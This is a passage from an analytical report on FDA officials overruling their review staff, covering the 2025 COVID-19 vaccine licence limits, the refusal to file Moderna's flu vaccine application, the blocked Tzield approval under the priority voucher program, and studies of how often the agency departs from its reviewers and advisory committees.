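The license covered people aged 65 and over and those aged 12 to 64 with at least one condition that put them at high risk. Because Novavax had changed its application that day, the FDA formally granted what the company had asked for. The company also agreed to run a placebo-controlled trial in healthy people aged 50 to 64, with a final report due by January 31, 2027.

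### The reviewers' figures and Prasad's

Prasad explained the Novavax decision in a memo of May 16. About 30 FDA scientists had recommended the broader approval, according to KEYT, a California television station. On May 30 he imposed the same limits on mNEXSPIKE, a lower-dose successor to Moderna's original COVID-19 vaccine, Spikevax. *Center Director Override Memo* (Prasad, 2025), which explains that decision, repeats much of the text of the Novavax memo. In both memos he praised the review team for "a commendable job" but disagreed with its conclusion.

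On Novavax, the two sides relied on these figures:

| Issue | Reviewers | Prasad |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 89.6% against symptomatic COVID-19 in a trial of about 30,000 adults, and 79.8% in about 2,200 adolescents | Those trials date from 2020 and 2021, before the omicron variants and before most people had some immunity |
| Updated versions | Antibody responses match those to earlier versions | Nobody knows how much protection a given rise in antibodies provides |
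| Danger of COVID-19 | A serious disease that had killed nearly 1.2 million Americans | The risk of death per infection has fallen about tenfold, and in 2022 was under 0.007% for people under 73 without other illnesses |
| Side effects | About 45,000 people vaccinated in trials, with myocarditis a known but rare risk | Uncommon harms may have gone undetected, and more heart, nerve and clotting problems occurred after vaccination |
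| Conclusion | Benefits outweigh risks from age 12 | Benefits outweigh risks only for older and high-risk people |

Prasad had identified a real gap in the reviewers' case. Their benefit-risk assessment is a single sentence that refers back to the data and to the seriousness of COVID-19. The 89.6 percent comes from participants who had never had a COVID-19 vaccine, and from infections before October 2021. It is a relative figure, so the vaccine's benefit to a healthy 30-year-old in 2025 depends on how likely that person is to become seriously ill without the shot. Wolfgang gave worldwide and national death totals but no estimate for healthy young people. Hahn had confused relative and absolute effects when discussing plasma in 2020, and here the reviewers reported the relative effect without estimating the absolute one.

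But Prasad did not do the calculation either. He estimated the danger of the disease but gave no rate for the vaccine's harms, so readers of the memo can't tell how much one exceeds the other. In Novavax's main trial, 3 of 19,735 vaccinated people and 1 of 9,847 on placebo developed inflammation of the heart or its lining within two weeks of the second dose. That is about 1.5 cases per 10,000 compared with 1, and chance could easily produce that difference. The reviewers had also noticed slightly more cases of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and stroke after vaccination, but found no warning sign when they searched the national database of reported side effects. That database is a weak check because many cases go unreported, but Prasad raised the imbalance without mentioning the search.

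Prasad cited two published analyses as evidence that vaccinating low-risk people could do net harm. Høeg was an author of both, and Prasad and Makary were also authors of the second. The first concerned Pfizer's mRNA vaccine in adolescents, so it is weak evidence about a protein vaccine. The Moderna memo makes the same claim with the same footnote numbers, 24 and 25, but those footnotes cite the article in which Prasad and Makary had announced their policy ten days earlier. The numbers were apparently left over from the earlier memo, which had different references.

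Prasad also distrusted observational studies of boosters, because people who choose extra doses tend to be healthier than those who don't. This "healthy vaccinee bias" is well documented. As proof, he cited an Israeli study that he described as one of the pivotal studies behind the first booster approvals. But the article in his footnote is dated December 2021, a month after the FDA had opened boosters to all adults.

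The dispute over mNEXSPIKE was narrower. The *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (2025) by Joseph Kulinski, who chaired the review, describes a trial that randomly assigned 11,454 people aged 12 and over to the new vaccine or an earlier Moderna one. COVID-19 developed in 560 of 5,679 people on the new vaccine and 617 of 5,687 on the earlier one. The new vaccine was about 9 percent more effective, with a confidence interval from 7 percent worse to 23 percent better. The FDA had required only that it be no more than 10 percent worse. FDA staff judged the two vaccines similar in safety and effectiveness, according to Denver7.

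Prasad objected that a comparison between two vaccines cannot show how well either works against the current virus. He was right, and the same objection would apply to any product tested against an older one whose effect might have faded. He also noted that only 5,706 people in the largest trial had received mNEXSPIKE. A side effect that never appeared among them could still occur in as many as about 1 in 1,900 people. He called the potential benefit for healthy people "at best, marginal".

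The two sides made different claims about how the virus evolves, and both can be true. Kulinski saw no sign that its evolution was slowing, which supports regular vaccine updates. Prasad cited an estimate that the coronavirus changes 24 times more slowly than influenza, which supports treating the two vaccines differently.

Prasad wanted randomized trials, and he thought only large ones could settle the question for low-risk people. The trials that Novavax and Moderna promised covered only ages 50 to 64, which left those vaccines unlicensed for healthy people aged 12 to 49, with no study planned for that group. Such trials also record too few deaths to measure whether a vaccine prevents death, the outcome he stressed most. By his own figure, if a trial enrolled 100,000 healthy people and half of them caught the virus, fewer than four would die. The trials can show whether a vaccine prevents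 symptomatic illness, but his memos gave that benefit little weight.

The strongest argument for Prasad is that how much evidence to demand is a policy choice, much like the narrower defence of Sebelius in the Plan B case. He had more support for it than she did. Califf, who ran the FDA again under Biden, had written that placebo-controlled trials of updated boosters in people at low risk would now be reasonable. Other wealthy countries had already stopped recommending annual shots for healthy younger adults. But Califf's remark supports running trials, and a regulator can require a trial while still allowing low-risk people to get the vaccine.

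Makary later told the Epoch Times that the FDA had granted the narrow approvals to gain leverage over manufacturers and make them run new trials in healthy people, according to NTD's *Top FDA Vaccine Official Overruled Reviewers 3 Times on COVID-19 Shots* (2025). This reason does not appear in the memos. If this account is accurate, the benefit-risk assessment in the memos only partly explains the limits.

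In July 2025 Prasad limited the license for Spikevax in young children to those at high risk. BioSpace's *Vinay Prasad Overruled Reviewers on Moderna's COVID-19 Shot for Kids* reports that the reviewers' conclusions supported a license covering all children from 6 months to 11 years, though NTD found it unclear exactly what they had recommended. Jeremy Faust, a Harvard physician and frequent critic of the administration, complained that Prasad never said where he thought the agency's scientists had gone wrong.

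For a while the limits were inconsistent. In June 2025 a healthy 30-year-old could still get Spikevax under its older, broader license but not mNEXSPIKE, which had done at least as well in a direct comparison. In August the FDA applied similar limits to the updated versions of Spikevax and Pfizer's vaccine. Doctors could still give the shots to people outside those limits, but CBS News notes that this could cause problems with insurance coverage and liability. That month Prasad also required two more studies from Novavax.

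### Moderna's influenza vaccine

The vaccine office's next conflict with Prasad began before the office had reviewed the application for mRNA-1010, Moderna's influenza vaccine. On February 3, 2026, Prasad signed a refusal-to-file letter, which the FDA sends when an initial check finds an application too incomplete to review. The usual reason is missing data or a serious defect that is plain without a full review.

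Moderna had tested the vaccine against a standard-dose flu shot in 40,805 people aged 50 and over, but the CDC prefers stronger flu vaccines for people 65 and over. Prasad wrote in the letter that the comparison group had not received the "best-available standard of care" (quoted in MedCity News, *Moderna Says FDA Refusal to Review mRNA Flu Vaccine Contradicts Federal Rules*) and that the trial was therefore not adequate and well controlled. He added that the FDA had advised Moderna on this before the trial. Moderna replied that it had supplied the analyses CBER asked for, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

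The firm also pointed out that these letters are customarily signed not by the center director but by the director of the relevant review office, who was then David Kaslow, Gruber's successor. *Trump official overruled FDA scientists to reject Moderna's flu shot* (Mole, 2026) recounts a report by the news site STAT, based on unnamed FDA officials, that career scientists were ready to review the application and that Kaslow had written a memo objecting to the refusal. BioSpace's *All the Ways Moderna's Flu Vaccine Rejection Letter Shocked Us* attributes the same account to three agency officials. Prasad's signature is on record and is consistent with the claim that the office would not sign, but the contents of Kaslow's memo are known only through the press.

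Prasad's scientific point was reasonable. If older people should be getting a stronger flu shot, beating the weaker one doesn't show that the new vaccine is a better choice for them. But reviewers normally judge what a trial proves during the review, and they can take the question to an advisory committee. The refusal would have ended the process before either could happen. Prasad's objection also didn't obviously apply to people aged 50 to 64, for whom the standard dose was an ordinary comparator.

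Moderna met with the FDA and proposed splitting the application by age, and the agency agreed to review it about two weeks after its refusal letter. An opinion article, CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*, attributes the reversal to pressure from scientists and the drug industry. Moderna sought full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those 65 and over, with a further study in the older group after approval (Pharmacy Times, 2026).

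In June the advisory committee voted 9 to 0 that the benefits outweighed the risks for people over 50 (Myshko, *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine*, 2026). In the large trial, 2.0 percent of people on the new vaccine caught laboratory-confirmed flu, compared with 2.8 percent on the standard shot (AJMC, *FDA Advisory Committee Supports Moderna mRNA Flu Vaccine Review*, 2026). At those rates, giving 125 people the new vaccine instead of the old one would prevent one case. The relative reduction in cases was 26.6 percent overall and 27.4 percent in those 65 and over (Pharmaceutical Executive, *FDA Approves Moderna's mRNA-Based Flu Vaccine*, 2026).

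The FDA approved the vaccine, under the name mFLUSIVA, on August 5, its target date, after Prasad had left the agency. It based full approval for ages 50 to 64 on the trial he had called inadequate. For older people, Consultant360 reports, the FDA relied on immune responses in another trial of 2,992 adults and required a confirmatory trial. The agency thus accepted part of his objection, since it did not treat the comparison with the standard dose as proof of benefit in people over 65. A review could have reached the same decision without the refusal. The refusal caused little delay, because Moderna expected to have supplies ready for the 2026–27 flu season, although the CDC had not yet recommended the vaccine two days after the approval (Barrie, 2026, *Moderna mRNA flu shot wins FDA approval but awaits CDC recommendations*).

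### What each side wrote down

In 2021 the officials above the vaccine office wanted wider use, and in 2025 they wanted narrower use. Krause objected both times. He left the agency after questioning boosters for everyone, and in 2025 he criticized Makary and his aides for eroding the FDA's credibility, as CBS News reports. Prasad's position changed when he joined the agency. He had previously criticized its leaders for overruling staff, including on Elevidys, as NTD notes.

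The main public evidence of the 2021 dispute is the committee's vote, the *Lancet* article and press reports about why two officials left. These show the views of the advisers and of Gruber and Krause, but readers have to infer how the FDA's leaders weighed them. The agency's own files document the 2025 disagreement. The FDA's *MNEXSPIKE* page lists the override memo under its own title next to the reviewers' summary, so anyone can compare the two, check the footnotes and find the weak points in each.

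The vaccine office also recorded what its superiors had told it to do. Wolfgang's recommendation for ages 12 and up stayed in the Novavax file as written, and the addendum attributes each later change to a request from the center director's office or the unnamed official. A September 2025 FDA memorandum on Spikevax notes that the center director's office had asked Moderna for additional human data. These entries show that the staff did not adopt the director's conclusions.

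FDA leaders made the 2025 decisions without the kind of independent opinion that was available in 2021. The reviewers had not taken Novavax's application to the advisory committee because they saw no issue that called for its advice. Prasad then raised several issues but did not convene the committee, though he could have. He and Makary announced their general policy in a medical journal on May 20, ten days before the mNEXSPIKE decision, without first putting it to a committee vote.

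That order of events also weakened any appeal. CBER's rule against disputing established policy could have blocked a reviewer who objected after May 20. The only appeal beyond the center was to the agency board, which checks only the process. The chief scientist chairs that board, and Prasad became the FDA's chief medical and scientific officer in 2025, though he would presumably have had to recuse himself from a case about his own center.

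The health department called the claim that he had overruled the agency's scientists "a distortion of the facts", although his own memo has the word "override" in its title. A spokesperson said he had evaluated all the evidence and made a judgment. The delegations of authority entitled him to do that, and his memos opened the judgment to criticism. The FDA treats refusal letters as confidential, however, and the public could read his letter on the flu vaccine only because Moderna posted it on its website.

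## Tzield and the priority voucher council, 2025–2026: refusal without a written reason

In April 2026 Tracy Beth Høeg, then the acting director of the FDA's drug center, CDER, stopped the approval of a new use for Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, although the review team had unanimously recommended it. She left no written review in the file, whereas Prasad had explained why he overruled the vaccine office in memos that anyone could check. Outsiders know the details because her successor, Michael Davis, set them out in a memo two months later, after she had lost her job. The FDA approved the new use on the day he signed the memo.

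Tzield had reached her through a fast-track program in which senior officials voted on individual drugs.

### Who picked the drugs

Commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program in June 2025. For a drug with a voucher, the FDA would aim to decide one to two months after the company's final submission, instead of the usual 10 to 12. The drug had to serve one of five priorities, which the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page lists as public health crises, breakthrough treatments, large unmet medical needs, manufacturing in the United States and affordability. The FDA planned to save time by having experts from across the agency review each application as a team instead of sending it from office to office, according to DCAT's *FDA Launches Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher To Expedite Drug Reviews*. The FDA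 awarded the first nine vouchers in October 2025 and had awarded 22 by April 2026.

Makary approved the program's written rules on December 5, after two rounds of awards. The revised version, the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), lets companies apply and lets reviewers, divisions or center leaders nominate a drug. A delegated official, such as the deputy chief medical officer, decides and records the reasons in a memo. Tzield got its voucher before these rules existed. Davis noted in the memo, which the FDA published, that neither Sanofi nor the review division had asked for one. That contradicts Makary's assertion that review staff had nominated the drugs, according to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026).

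Unnamed FDA employees claimed that political appointees had steered vouchers to companies that had signed drug-pricing agreements with the administration, according to a STAT report summarized in *This Week* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The consumer group CSPI (2026) counted 10 drugs from such companies among the 22. This fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, because affordability was one of the published criteria and a company that had agreed to cut prices would meet it. The president's influence on the psychedelic awards is clearer. On April 18, 2026, Trump issued an executive order directing the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later the agency announced three.

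### A vote by senior officials

A review council also discussed the drugs of companies with vouchers. The FDA compared it to a tumor board, the hospital meeting where specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment. The commissioner chaired the council but did not vote on approvals. The voting members were the principal deputy commissioner, the chief medical and scientific officer and his deputy, the directors of CDER and CBER, and two of the commissioner's advisers. Managers and experts from the review side could join them for a particular drug. The review team presented its case, and the members then described the balance of benefit and risk as favorable, uncertain, unfavorable or impossible to determine.

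The council's majority view went to the center director, who then gave the review team their own recommendation. Under the guide, the director had to explain that recommendation in writing, whether or not the council agreed. The reviewers then finalized their reviews, and the application returned to the normal process. The program thus made it routine for the director to give a view before the reviews were final. In the eteplirsen case, the agency's dispute board had criticized Janet Woodcock for something similar, announcing her conclusion before she had read the written reviews.

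In January 2026 the health department said that the center directors' recommendations were not binding (Sutter, 2026, *US FDA CNPV Reviews Clarified*). Sutter noted that reviewers and the officials who sign could still feel pressure to follow them. The FDA's slides for a February staff meeting, *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), left the signature with the office or division director, "though the management chain may override pursuant to existing procedures". A division director could therefore sign a decision that the center director disagreed with, and the center director could then reverse it.

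An Associated Press report carried by Newsday described doubts among top FDA officials about who had the legal authority to approve drugs in the voucher program. PBS's version, *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, reported that reviewers complained of receiving little information and that managers told some of those working on an obesity pill they could skip certain regulatory steps. The AP did not name the employees who gave these accounts.

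Other critics spoke openly. Aaron Kesselheim, who had resigned from the advisory committee over aducanumab, told the AP that a review of one to two months had no scientific precedent. Peter Stein, the former head of the Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (quoted in RAPS's *DIA*). Two former CDER directors, George Tidmarsh and Richard Pazdur, also raised concerns. Pazdur said that political leaders had "breached" the firewall between themselves and the scientific reviewers (DiAngelo, Gaffney and Pagliarulo, 2026, *More FDA leaders are departing*).

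Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reports that Makary answered that the agency had to "try new things". The FDA maintained that the legal standards for approval were the same with or without a voucher, and it did not approve every drug in the program. When it let several target dates slip in January, Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, told Reuters that the delays were "a very good sign" because they showed the agency was willing to stop and check.

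### What the reviewers concluded about Tzield

Type 1 diabetes develops when the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. In stage 3, when most people learn they have it, the pancreas no longer makes enough insulin, and patients usually need injections. Tzield, an antibody given by infusion over about two weeks, acts on the immune cells that attack the pancreas. The FDA approved it in 2022 to delay stage 3 in people at an earlier stage. In July 2025 Sanofi asked the FDA to approve it for people aged 8 and older who had recently reached stage 3.

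The evidence came from PROTECT, a randomized, double-blind trial that compared the drug with a placebo in newly diagnosed children and adolescents. The pancreas releases a fragment called C-peptide whenever it makes insulin, so its level in the blood after a standard meal shows how much insulin a patient still produces. C-peptide declined significantly more slowly in patients on Tzield. The reviewers accepted C-peptide as a surrogate endpoint that could support accelerated approval. The confirmatory trial, which had already started, was meant to test whether the extra insulin makes patients healthier.

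The dispute was about safety. Some patients in the trial had developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. Another concern was Epstein-Barr virus, which most people carry for life without symptoms. A drug that weakens the immune system can reactivate the virus, which in rare cases makes white blood cells multiply out of control. Høeg was also worried about cancer.

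The reviewers examined the individual cases of ketoacidosis and serious infection and concluded that Tzield had probably not caused them. Specialists in viruses and blood cancers found it plausible that the drug could reactivate Epstein-Barr virus, as similar drugs do, and recommended a boxed warning. At Høeg's request, the office that monitors the safety of marketed drugs reviewed five cases of tumors or other abnormal growths and could not establish that the drug had caused them. In a statement quoted in BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*, Sanofi said that three of the more than 1,000 patients treated over 30 years of development had developed cancer.

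Høeg's concern was reasonable. Trials with about 1,000 treated patients cannot rule out a small increase in a rare cancer, and she was being asked to accept that risk in children for a benefit measured only by a laboratory test. To limit the risk and keep studying it, the reviewers recommended a narrower use, stronger warnings and long-term follow-up of patients.

### Three votes and a missed date

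| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 21, 2025 | The FDA receives the application and sets a target date of January 21 |
| October 24 | The FDA tells Sanofi that Tzield has a voucher |
| October 28 | The council votes for the first time |
| November 24 | Sanofi submits a major amendment, which moves the target date to April 21 |
| December 3 | Makary appoints Høeg acting director of CDER |
| February 2, 2026 | Makary, Høeg and Prasad attend a briefing without a vote |
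| April 1 and April 8 | The council votes again, twice |
| April 9 | Høeg tells the reviewers and two senior managers that she cannot approve the application |
| April 21 | The FDA tells Sanofi that it will miss the target date to hold an advisory committee meeting |
| Mid-May | Høeg loses her post |
| June 12 | Davis signs his memo, and the FDA approves the new use |

Davis recorded that all three council meetings ended in a vote and that Høeg objected at each, but not how the votes came out, so it is unclear whether she was in the majority. At the first meeting, only one of the eight reviews Davis later relied on was complete. The report on tumors that Høeg had requested was dated April 14, five days after she told the team she could not approve the drug. She may have seen a draft, but the dates suggest that she made up her mind before the report was final.

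In May, STAT reported the disagreement, citing unnamed sources, and said that Sanofi had asked to leave the voucher program. Sanofi declined to discuss its talks with the agency. The same week, Makary told CNBC that every decision to accept or reject a product during his tenure had followed the primary review team's recommendation. His statement was accurate for Tzield only because the FDA had not yet accepted or rejected the drug.

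The program was meant to save time, but the FDA approved the drug almost eleven months after receiving the application, about as long as an ordinary review takes. Without the voucher, the target date would still have been January 21, later moved to April 21, and the division would probably have approved the drug by then.

### The missing document and the signature

Davis, who had been Høeg's deputy, took over in mid-May and had to decide whether to proceed with the advisory committee meeting. He read the reviews, met the team and found that it had reached "reasonable, scientifically justified conclusions". Høeg had not written any review explaining how she had analyzed the safety findings or weighed the division's recommendation, its proposed label changes and the specialists' reports, so Davis included no opposing view in his memo. Axios' *The FDA's industry-friendly about-face* called the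 agency's release of the memo unusual.

The memo is one official's account, written to justify reversing a predecessor who could no longer add to the file. But anyone in the agency could check his central claim, that the document did not exist. When she told the team that she could not approve the drug, the voucher guide had for months required center directors to give their reasons in writing.

He also pointed out that Høeg had never been the official responsible for signing the decision. Tzield was already on the market, so the application was a supplement, and the delegations of authority assign supplements to the director or deputy of the relevant division, in this case the one responsible for diabetes drugs. Høeg told the team that she "could not approve" the application, but it did not need her signature.

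The written rules gave her, as center director, two ways to intervene. She could recommend refusal under the voucher guide, though her recommendation would not bind the division. Or she could review the division's decision as its supervisor and reverse it, in which case her reasons belonged in the administrative file. She did neither in writing. A division director could in theory have signed the approval on April 10, but only by defying her, and she had the power to reverse it.

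Her action was closer to a veto by delay. It had the effect of an override for as long as she stayed in office, but it produced no refusal letter or memo that anyone could challenge. In 2004, by contrast, Steven Galson signed the Plan B refusal himself and had to defend his reasons to investigators.

Without a written decision, her staff also could not take the dispute to the agency's review board, which hears a scientist's appeal only after the center director has issued one. Staff could have tried to force a decision through CDER's urgent procedure, Procedure C, which ends with a memo from the director. But that takes up to 50 business days, so an appeal filed on April 9 could have run past June 12.

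The best defence of Høeg is that she proposed to take the question to outside experts in public, which Prasad had not done for the COVID-19 vaccines. Høeg would have had to make her case in front of the reviewers. Davis cancelled the meeting because the FDA didn't have to hold one, it would have taken time and staff, and none of the reviews had suggested that it would help. These reasons are sound when everyone agrees, but a center director who disagrees with her whole review team about whether a drug is safe for children has more reason than most to ask for outside advice. By Davis's account, the center decides whether to convene a committee, so one director's judgment replaced another's.

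Davis signed his memo at 1:03 p.m. on June 12. At 3:38 p.m. Mahtab Niyyati, the diabetes division's acting associate director for therapeutic review, signed the approval letter, which is in the FDA's *Approval Package* (2026). Davis had named the division's director or deputy as the signatory, so Niyyati presumably signed under a further delegation. The accelerated approval covers patients aged 8 to 17 but not the adults in Sanofi's original request. The label has a boxed warning about Epstein-Barr and other viruses. Sanofi must complete the confirmatory trial by June 2029, and results are expected in 2028, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi wins type 1 diabetes nod for Tzield* (2026).

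### Changing the official instead of the decision

Officials above Høeg fired her rather than formally overruling her, and her successor then made a different choice. She had also gained her authority over the drug through a personnel change. When she first objected to Tzield in October 2025, she was an adviser in the commissioner's office with one vote on the council, and five weeks later she ran the center reviewing the drug.

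The post had come open twice in a month. Tidmarsh resigned in early November during an investigation into whether he had used his regulatory powers to pursue a personal vendetta. Pazdur, a veteran of the agency, replaced him and filed for retirement three weeks later. Makary called Høeg "the right scientist to fully modernize CDER", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA names Tracy Beth Høeg, fresh from vaccine safety probe*. An unnamed agency source said Høeg had never supervised a drug review, according to CBS News' *Appointment of controversial FDA official rocking agency like "an atom bomb"*. Nothing on record suggests that Makary chose her because of Tzield.

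The evidence on why she lost the job is just as thin, and comes mainly from her own account in an interview with the journalist Maryanne Demasi. In *FDA official Tracy Høeg fired after refusing to resign*, Demasi reports that two FDA officials, whom Høeg would not identify, told her to resign or be fired and said the order came from someone "way above their pay grade". Høeg suspected she was fired because she was close to Makary, who had resigned days earlier. She also described industry pressure that reached her through senior management, by phone and text message. The health department declined to comment on her departure.

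Prasad had left CBER at the end of April while the FDA was investigating his conduct at work, according to BioSpace. His critics had accused him of retaliating against employees who disagreed with him. Under his successors, the agency approved Moderna's flu vaccine and Replimune's melanoma therapy and reopened its reviews of two gene therapies, for Huntington's disease and Hunter syndrome. But it rejected Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy a second time, which the company's chief executive blamed on the attitude Prasad had left behind.

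Both reversals favored the company. Davis's memo reads as if they marked a return of deference to career scientists, but in the Replimune case the new leaders approved a therapy that the primary clinical review team still wanted to refuse. Tim Hunt, who heads a trade group for gene and cell therapy companies, welcomed the end of the previous leaders' "unhealthy fixation on methodological purity", Axios reports.

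By mid-May, nearly every seat on the voucher council was vacant or held by an acting official, as DiAngelo and colleagues noted. Mondaq's *Will The CNPV Program See Its First Birthday?* reported that an official in the commissioner's office had written that council meetings would "no longer be routinely required". In November, Reuters reported, citing six anonymous sources, that the agency had shelved the program. It also reported, citing internal documents, that the council had gone dormant. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* quoted an FDA spokesperson's reply that work under the program was "ongoing". In August, the FDA had approved a voucher drug for pancreatic cancer six and a half months before its deadline. The council had never considered the drug, so at least in that case the speed did not depend on a vote by senior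 officials.

### Flavored vapes and the empty commissioner's office

The dispute that reportedly cost Makary his job was about e-cigarettes, which also need the FDA's authorization. According to Fierce Biotech's *Makary's FDA reforms 'continue to move forward' despite leadership turmoil*, he resigned after reports that Trump planned to fire him for being reluctant to approve new fruit-flavored vapes. Multiple unnamed sources gave a similar account in CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. In November, Makary told CBS News that "big tobacco" had used its connections in the administration to press him repeatedly to approve vapes that appeal to children, and added, "I wouldn't do it."

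Makary has an interest in this explanation because it is more flattering than the alternatives. He had also faced criticism over rare-disease decisions and staff turmoil. But the two accounts agree on the main point, and the FDA did authorize its first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes in 2026, for adult smokers trying to quit. If the White House did force him out over vapes, it had no need to overrule him on any product.

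In August, Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a physician and White House policy adviser, to replace him. Senators from both parties questioned whether she would be willing to disagree with the president, especially on vaccines. The White House withdrew her nomination on November 17, the day before a committee vote. Axios cited an unnamed senior official who said she lacked support in Congress. Bill Cassidy, the committee's Republican chairman, publicly disputed this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026), he believed she had the votes and blamed the withdrawal on anti-abortion senators, who had wanted commitments the administration would not give. The FDA was reviewing the safety of the abortion pill mifepristone at Trump's request and had promised to report by March. If Cassidy is right, the senators were using the confirmation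 to win promises on "life issues" during that review.

Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run the FDA's food division, had been acting commissioner since May. Jensen (2026), in *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*, reports that in September the department made Davis and CBER's acting director, Karim Mikhail, permanent, which gave the centers more stability than the commissioner's office. At least ten people had held the two center director posts since the start of 2025.

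On November 30, Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner would replace Diamantas, whose resignation takes effect on December 4, according to a letter seen by STAT. Brenner had been the agency's principal deputy commissioner and a member of the voucher council. CBS News, citing the AP, reported that she directed vaccine staff in April 2025 to delay the decision on Novavax's COVID-19 shot. She had since become a senior counselor to Kennedy.

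Acting agency heads can typically serve about seven months, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so a succession of temporary commissioners is likely. Before the withdrawal, Cassidy had warned that short-term leaders would "probably" be more open to the secretary's influence than a confirmed commissioner. A confirmed commissioner can at least point to the Senate's approval when refusing an instruction, though Makary had been confirmed and still lost his job.

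Kennedy also named Jeff Vacirca, an oncologist who runs a large cancer practice in New York, as deputy commissioner for drugs from early 2027. In August, anonymous sources had told CNBC that such a post would be a way for the administration to exert more influence over the agency (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026). Vacirca also sits on the boards of two health care companies, Caris Life Sciences and Assertio Therapeutics (BioSpace, *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*, 2026). Whether he can overrule a review team depends on what the commissioner delegates to him. Under the 2025 delegations, seven officials besides the commissioner could already approve a drug on their own signature, and the commissioner can add an eighth without asking Congress.

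## What the cases share, where they differ, and how common overrides are

Most of the disputes from Plan B to Tzield became public because somebody sued, resigned, appealed or talked to a reporter. They show how officials overrule reviewers, but not how often. To find out, researchers have searched the files that the FDA publishes after it approves a drug and compared advisory committee votes with the agency's later decisions.

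### Disagreements on file

*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers the approval packages for all 174 new drugs listed in the FDA's database as approved from 2011 through 2015. Forty-two packages (24.1 percent) recorded at least one disagreement among reviewers or managers. Only 12 (6.9 percent), or two to three a year, recorded a disagreement about whether to approve the drug. The rest concerned which patients should get the drug or the terms of approval, such as warnings, later studies and label wording.

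There were probably fewer than 12 overrides among these drugs. The count of 12 can include a dispute between two reviewers that their division director settled by siding with one of them, which is ordinary management. The FDA also required a later study or a risk-management program for 11 of the 12 drugs, so the people who argued against approval may still have won conditions.

The count also omits refusals against the reviewers' advice, because the FDA publishes these packages only for drugs it approves. Medical reviewers opposed approval in five of the disputes and statisticians in three, while office directors took part in five and never opposed approval. This does not prove that senior officials are more lenient than their staff, because any drug that an office director had successfully opposed would not be in the sample. GAO's comparison of Plan B with other over-the-counter applications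 is one of the few counts that include refusals.

The 174 drugs include no vaccines, gene therapies, emergency authorizations or new uses of old drugs. Only two products in the seven cases, eteplirsen and aducanumab, are the kind the researchers counted, and the FDA approved both after 2015. The count also misses any disagreements that staff didn't write down or the agency didn't publish. MacGregor and colleagues noted that the FDA was moving from separate reviews by each discipline to a single integrated review, which might leave disagreements out.

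### Committee votes, after one year and after many

Advisory committee votes are easier to count than internal disputes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes by the FDA's drug committees from 2010 through 2021 with the agency's later actions. The actions matched the votes 88 percent of the time. The FDA eventually approved 97 percent of the new drugs that got a positive vote and 33 percent of those that got a negative one.

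Approving a third of the drugs that advisers voted against sounds like frequent overruling, but timing explains much of it. When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, the median wait was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. In that time a company could finish another trial. The results look very different depending on when the researchers checked:

| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 30, 2022 |
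|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, but no approval | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Negative vote, but approval | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its committee in 22 of the 30 disagreements. By the end of the study it had been more lenient in 20 of the 25 that remained. (The totals differ because the researchers dropped eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced.)

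This explains an apparent conflict with an earlier study of 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015, summarized in Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019). In that study, the FDA departed from its committees 22 percent of the time and was stricter in three-quarters of those cases. But the study covered only the first year, and 29 of the 48 new products that the FDA held back after a favorable vote later won approval.

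Approvals that go directly against a committee's advice are therefore rare. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports a study by the consultancy 3D Communications, which found six approvals after a negative vote from 2017 through 2022. One earlier example is selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma. Its committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for a further trial, but the FDA approved it in 2019 without waiting. Vinay Prasad, then a professor in Oregon, criticized that decision on his podcast because of the drug's toxicity, and six years later he was overruling reviewers himself.

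Agreement between the FDA and its committees doesn't prove that the committees have influence, because the agency may have already reached the same answer. The FDA also decides when to consult a committee. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 a year in 2020 and 2021. An official who expects a committee to disagree can skip the meeting, so the disagreement is never counted.

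Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, searched more than 10,000 records and found only 15 studies that tested such influences. One tried to measure the effect of committee votes, using data from 1997 to 2006, long before most of the disputes described here. Drugs with more yes votes were more likely to be approved and were approved sooner, and the party in the White House made no difference to how the FDA treated the advice. None of the 15 studies tested whether political pressure changes approval decisions.

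### Disputed drugs and later safety warnings

Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, followed the same 174 drugs and found that the FDA later took a safety action, such as adding a warning or withdrawing the drug, on 38.1 percent of the disputed drugs and 62.1 percent of the others. If reviewers' objections were a sign of danger, the disputed drugs should have had the higher rate.

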